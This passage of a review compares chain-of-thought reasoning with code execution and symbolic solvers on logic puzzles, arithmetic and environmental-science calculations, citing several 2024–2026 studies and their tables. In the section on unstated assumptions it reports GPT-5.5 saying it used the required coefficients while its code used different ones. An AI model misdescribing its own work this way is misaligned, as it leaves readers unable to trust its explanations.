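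Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, had used a similar middle condition to find out why chain of thought helps. They first collected results from 110 papers, in which chain of thought raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks and 12.3 on mathematics. On tasks outside mathematics, logic and symbolic reasoning, the average rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%. They then had models write a formal plan for each problem, either a Python program or a set of logical statements, and compared three ways of getting an answer from it. Models usually did worse when they stated the answer immediately than when they worked through the plan step by step, and passing the plan to an interpreter or solver was best in most settings.

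Sprague and colleagues concluded that chain of thought helps mainly with carrying out symbolic steps, and that a solver does this better. However, they prompted the model differently in the tool condition, so its plans there may have differed from those in the other conditions. Tong and colleagues removed this uncertainty by running the same program that the model had simulated.

Tong and colleagues also argue that code contains everything useful in a text solution. In their mathematical model, each solution has a core that determines the answer and some irrelevant variation in wording. A linear predictor's expected squared error is then

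error = error from the core + *v*ᵀΣ*v*,

where *v* describes how heavily the predictor relies on the wording and Σ measures how much the wording varies. They assume that ordinary language has all the irrelevant variation of code and some more, so Σ is at least as large for language and code can never do worse. This proof is only as good as its assumption that the extra wording carries no useful information.

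The supporting experiment gave mixed results. Models translated their programs into ordinary language, and the researchers added either these translations or the original text solutions to the question. In the main test, the two helped about equally. In a follow-up with Claude Haiku 4.5, accuracy was 32.7% with the question alone, 55.7% with the original text solutions and at most 50.0% with the translations. The programs or their translations had apparently lost useful information. This doesn't weaken the main result, which compares accuracy directly.

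The size of the gain varied greatly between tasks:

| Tasks | Text | Simulated code | Executed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic arithmetic (3) | 46.2% | 47.3% | 86.2% |
| Binary search (1) | 22.4% | 28.6% | 32.9% |
| Selection and string matching in linear time (4) | 4.8% | 5.0% | 7.5% |
| Tasks that take quadratic time (16) | 10.3% | 10.5% | 38.9% |
| Hard optimisation problems (6) | 17.6% | 16.8% | 69.7% |
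| Other tasks (10) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The row of zeros is suspicious because it includes sorting, which Python can do with a single command. The cause may be the wording of these tasks or the format of their answers. The tasks make up about a tenth of the problems, and leaving them out would raise the overall scores without changing the pattern.

A more serious limitation is that none of the six models was among the strongest of 2026. Tong and colleagues tested two stronger ones on 350 problems. GPT-5.4 scored 42.6% in text, 41.4% with simulated code and 54.0% with executed code, a much smaller gain. The last score excludes 26 problems, and counting them as failures lowers it to 50.0%. The three scores for Claude Opus 4.6 can't be compared with one another because they cover 330, 158 and 138 problems.

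A rough formula helps to explain when an executor should be worth using. Suppose a model understands a problem with probability *u*. Having understood it, the model writes a correct program with probability *t* and carries out the solution correctly in text with probability *e*. If the executor makes no errors, then

gain = *u* × (*t* − *e*).

Deep searches and large numbers lower *e*, which makes the executor more valuable. Unstated assumptions lower *t*, because a program has to state them explicitly. A stronger model raises all three probabilities, so it can increase or decrease the gain.

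### The depth of the search

Logic-grid puzzles directly test a system's ability to search. A puzzle describes a row of houses, each with a different owner, pet, drink and so on, and gives clues that determine which belongs where. A puzzle with *H* houses and *F* features has (*H*!)ᶠ possible arrangements, so a large one can require a long search.

He and Wang (2025), in *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?*, used 1,000 of these puzzles, from a set called ZebraLogic. Their main model was GPT-4o, which was already old when the paper appeared in December 2025. It scored 28.2% with chain of thought and 71.7% when it stated the clues as constraints in Python and a solver library did the search. The table compares this hybrid with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of their models that reasoned in text:

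| Houses × features | Possible arrangements | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, text | GPT-4o with Python solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 2 | 4 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 × 3 | 216 | 62.5% | 87.5% |
| 4 × 4 | 331,776 | 10% | 75% |
| 5 × 5 | about 25 billion | 0% | 42.5% |
| 6 × 6 | about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 0% | 12.5% |

Text reasoning collapsed first, but the hybrid's accuracy also declined, since larger puzzles have more clues to translate and a solver can run out of time. On puzzles with four houses, the version that used Prolog, a logic programming language, fell from 70% accuracy with five features to 0% with six. Such a sudden drop looks more like a failed search than a gradual increase in translation errors.

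The comparison was also uneven. He and Wang took the text scores from a public set of results, while the Python version received a worked example that translated each clue into a constraint. Without the example, Python scored 38.1%, only 9.9 points above chain of thought. The example added another 33.6 points, but they did not test whether one would also help the model reason in text. They allowed up to ten attempts when code contained a syntax error, but with the example, GPT-4o solved 84% of 160 medium-sized puzzles whether it had one attempt or ten.

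Newer models no longer need a solver for these puzzles. In *HyperLogic*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave 200 of them to GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Without tools, the models answered between 98.5% and 100% correctly, far better than GPT-4o did even with a solver.

To find problems where tools still help, Zhang, Peng and colleagues built a harder set of 100 logic problems in Chinese. The descriptions average 8,700 characters, and the rules depend on one another, so a solver can't divide a problem into independent parts. Seven models from summer 2026 answered in a single call without tools, then worked as agents in a sandbox where they could write code and install solvers. In a third condition, the sandbox also contained a library for stating logic problems and passing them to a suitable solver.

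| Model | No tools | Sandbox | Sandbox with library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.6% | 55.7% | 57.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.0% | 41.3% | 43.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 13.7% | 40.3% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 12.0% | 39.3% | 38.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.3% | 26.0% | 20.0% |
| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 5.0% | 26.0% | 33.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 3.0% | 20.7% | 31.3% |

The sandbox raised every score by 16.7 to 40.1 points, but it let agents work for up to three hours over many steps as well as run code. No condition gave the models the same time without code, so the test can't show how much of the gain came from running code.

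Results on an easier problem set from the same project suggest that search was a large part of the difficulty. When the models answered those problems without tools, 50% to 64% of each model's errors were lists or counts that missed valid cases or included invalid ones. Misread rules accounted for only 12% to 26%. An exhaustive program checks every case, so it should prevent many of the listing and counting errors if its rules are right.

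The hard problems remained difficult even with tools. The models did worst, at 15.3% in the sandbox, on problems that involved finding a minimal set of rules that together cause a contradiction. To solve one, a program has to find a contradictory set of rules and then confirm that removing any one of them resolves the contradiction. If the program uses the solver only to find a contradiction, the solver's result is exact, but the set of rules may not be minimal.

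The library had a less consistent effect. Five models improved and two got worse. Several of the changes were small compared with the variation between runs. Kimi K3's score rose by 1.7 points, but its scores with the library had a standard deviation of 8.9. In the plain sandbox, most models wrote ordinary Python that listed possible assignments and filtered them. With the library and its manual available, the share of coded attempts that used a solver rose by 19 to 45 points for every model. Doubao seldom used the library, but imported a different solver in 52% of its coded attempts, up from 18%.

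Zhang, Peng and colleagues also did an analysis limited to cases where a model had written code for the library and had answered in both sandbox conditions. In these cases, GLM-5.3 improved from 51.6% to 74.2%, while DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 59.3% to 42.6%. A specialised library lets a model express a problem more directly than plain Python does, but the model has to learn the library's language from a manual and can then mistranslate a rule.

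This test may favour GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, because they wrote the formal versions of the problems from which solvers computed the reference answers. A human expert oversaw the checks on these translations, but a misreading that both models shared could have gone undetected and raised their scores.

Using a program that people have already written gives a cleaner test of reasoning depth. In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on stories about families and pictures of simple objects. They compared the model answering questions with chain of thought to a hybrid in which the model only extracted the facts, such as who is whose daughter, and a fixed program did the reasoning. The hybrid's accuracy stayed high as the questions needed more steps, while chain of thought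 fell behind.

In this result, the hybrid used a program that somebody had written for the task, so *t* depends only on extracting the facts. Stein and colleagues also show a case in which ChatGPT had to write its own program to answer a question about a picture and wrote the wrong one. They consider choosing the symbols and the program the main remaining problem.

### The size of the numbers and the length of the calculation

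A calculator should help more when the numbers are large, and it did in He and Wang's tests of GPT-4o. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the model scored 94.6% with chain of thought and 87.7% when it wrote Python without a worked example. GSM-Hard replaces a number in each problem with a random larger one of up to seven digits. On this set, chain of thought fell to 69.1% and Python to 75.7%, so the Python hybrid went from 6.9 points behind to 6.6 points ahead.

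Larger numbers can't explain all of the decline. Accuracy with Python fell 12 points, even though Python multiplies seven-digit numbers as reliably as one-digit ones. Random replacements can make a story strange, for instance by giving it a fractional or negative number of objects, and a model may then misinterpret it. If such misinterpretations also lowered the accuracy of text reasoning by 12 points, arithmetic accounts for about 13.5 of the 25.5 points it lost. Arithmetic probably accounts for a much smaller loss in the best 2026 models, which make few errors even when adding numbers with hundreds of digits.

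A 2026 study of scientific calculations found hardly any advantage in accuracy. Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, collected 436 textbook problems about topics such as air pollution and cloud formation. In the code condition, the model wrote a Python function, and the researchers ran it and graded the numbers it returned. In the text condition, the model did the calculation itself. Both conditions gave the model up to five attempts if its answer was unreadable, but none if the answer was wrong. The table shows two settings for each model, with and without extended reasoning:

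| Model | Text | Code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, reasoning on | 95.6% | 97.6% | +2.0 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning off | 88.1% | 90.8% | +2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, reasoning on | 90.2% | 91.1% | +0.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash, reasoning off | 83.1% | 81.7% | −1.4 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B, reasoning on | 85.5% | 88.5% | +3.0 |
| Qwen-3.6-27B, reasoning off | 80.3% | 79.4% | −0.9 |

The average gain is about one point. Most of these calculations are short, so the models could already do them in text. Any answer within 5% of the correct value also counted as correct. That is reasonable for atmospheric science, but it means that small arithmetic errors an executor would have prevented do not lower the score.

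Over the whole set, text answers used about 1.5 times as many tokens as code answers. When answering in text, GPT-5.5 with reasoning ran out of output space seven times on three long problems. The longest of these has 11 parts, and a program of fewer than 40 lines solved it. The seven failures account for about half a point of this model's two-point difference.

Text and code also led to different kinds of errors. One problem asks for the diameter *D* of a particle with *n* electric charges that moves through an electric field as readily as a particle of diameter *D*₀ with one charge. The equation is

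*n* × *C*(*D*) / *D* = *C*(*D*₀) / *D*₀,

where the correction *C* depends on the unknown diameter. No formula gives *D* directly, so the model has to guess a value, check it and improve it. For two charges, the correct answer is 151.6 nanometres. In one set of runs, a program narrowed the range step by step until it reached 151.5. Three of the text answers stopped after a single substitution and gave 160.0, 161.8 and 178.7, although GPT-5.5 with reasoning found 151.7.

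Ran and colleagues present this as an example of a model replacing an iteration with a shortcut when it answers in text, but the models didn't do this consistently. Over three runs, five of the six settings solved the problem most of the time in text, compared with four in code. A problem about the flow of moisture near a droplet gives stronger evidence. The law it uses contains a minus sign, which the models kept in 14 of 18 code answers but only 6 of 18 text answers. A model answering in text can write the law correctly and then report a number that doesn't follow from it, whereas the number a program returns has to follow from its code. A few programs also dropped the sign, however.

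### Unstated assumptions

He and Wang's results reversed on EntailmentBank, a set of questions in which a conclusion follows from everyday scientific facts. GPT-4o scored 81.8% with chain of thought and 27.4% when it translated the facts into Prolog. For example, if the facts state that plants absorb carbon dioxide from the air, a reader can see at once that less of it is then left in the air. Prolog can draw that conclusion only if the model has also written a rule that absorbing a substance reduces the amount left behind.

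Some of the 54-point gap may come from the set-up. He and Wang gave the model no worked example for this task, although an example had raised Prolog's score on the house puzzles from 28.9% to 58.8%. They also didn't test a Python version. Still, an example can only show a model how to write rules, not supply the assumptions each new question needs. A milder form of this problem probably explains why chain of thought scored higher on GSM8K, where the arithmetic is easy and the wording often only implies the relationships.

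Scientific formulas also apply only under certain conditions. Ran and colleagues created 67 problems by changing one condition in a textbook problem so that the usual method no longer worked. When a model had solved the original problem, its failure rate on the altered version ranged from 3% for the most robust model setting to 36% for the least. The models did worst when the change took a formula outside its valid range, solving only 42% of those problems. Many wrong answers exactly matched the value the researchers had predicted for a model that ignored the change. The 3% is probably too low for frontier models in general, because the researchers kept only problems that a frontier model could solve.

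An interpreter can't correct a wrong formula, but people can inspect the code it runs. In one problem about smoke from a chimney, GPT-5.5 wrote that it was using the set of coefficients the question required, but its code used a different set. A reader who saw only the explanation and the final number would have had no reason to suspect this.

### When the system must also learn the rules

The hybrids described so far used known operations, such as Python's arithmetic or a solver's search. *Neural-Symbolic Integration with Evolvable Policies*, by Thoma, Vassiliades and Michael (2026), describes a hybrid that has to discover its rules. The input is a row of eight handwritten digits, where each 1 means "true" and each 2 means "false". A hidden list of if-then rules turns the row into a yes-or-no answer, with later rules overriding earlier ones.

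The hybrid starts with no rules and an untrained image network. In each generation, it creates variants of the current system, some of which add a random rule or simplify the latest one. For each training example, the system works backwards from the labelled answer to the digit readings that would produce it under the variant's rules, and trains the network to favour those readings. It then selects one variant to start the next generation, preferring those that improved.

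Thoma and colleagues compared this system with a conventional image network on 150 datasets, five for each of 30 lists of rules. The conventional network had the same image-processing layers but learned the yes-or-no answers directly. Its median accuracy was above 98%, and the hybrid's approached 99%.

The hybrid needed far more computation than the conventional network. Each generation contained at least 12 variants, each trained for five passes through the data, so two generations used more training than the conventional network's 100 passes. A run could last up to 500 generations. Some conventional networks never learned the task properly, and the hybrid sometimes got stuck with a reader that gave every image the same label. In one run, this lasted from generation 3 to generation 21 before the system recovered and passed 99% at generation 74.

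The hybrid had little chance of beating the conventional network on accuracy in this test. Eight true-or-false values have only 256 combinations, and the 20,000 training examples covered each one about 78 times on average. The conventional network could therefore succeed by reading the digits and memorising at most 256 answers, and no test used combinations that were missing from training. Symbolic rules should be most useful on unfamiliar combinations, as when DeepProbLog's addition rule worked on longer numbers. The hybrid did provide a list of rules that a person can read and check, and Thoma and colleagues describe the extra computation as the trade-off for this.

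### The strength of the model

The same tool can help a weak model without helping a strong one. Python raised the GSM8K score of CodeLlama 13B, a small model trained for programming, from 22.1% to 38.9%, but lowered GPT-4o's. Tong and colleagues' results show a similar pattern among models that write about equally good programs. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini scored 47.1% and 49.1% with executed code. Execution added 23.5 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36.1 for GPT-4o-mini, because Claude Haiku 4.5 was better at simulating its programs.

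On Zhang, Peng and colleagues' hard problems, the stronger models gained more from the sandbox. The four that did best on the easier set gained 27 to 40 points, and the other three gained 17 to 21. No model could do much of the search in text, so *e* was low for all of them, and the gains differed because some models were better at understanding the rules and turning them into programs. A code interpreter also helped some models more than others when Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested them on competition mathematics.

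For a given task, the gain may therefore rise and then fall as models improve. A weak model can't write the program, a better one can write it but can't do the same work in text, and a still better one can do both. On the house puzzles, the gain has already risen and fallen. Solvers greatly improved GPT-4o's score but could add at most 1.5 points for the three models that now solve nearly all of the puzzles. On the harder logic problems, better programs still bring larger gains, and even the best model with a sandbox and a solver library got 43% of the problems wrong.
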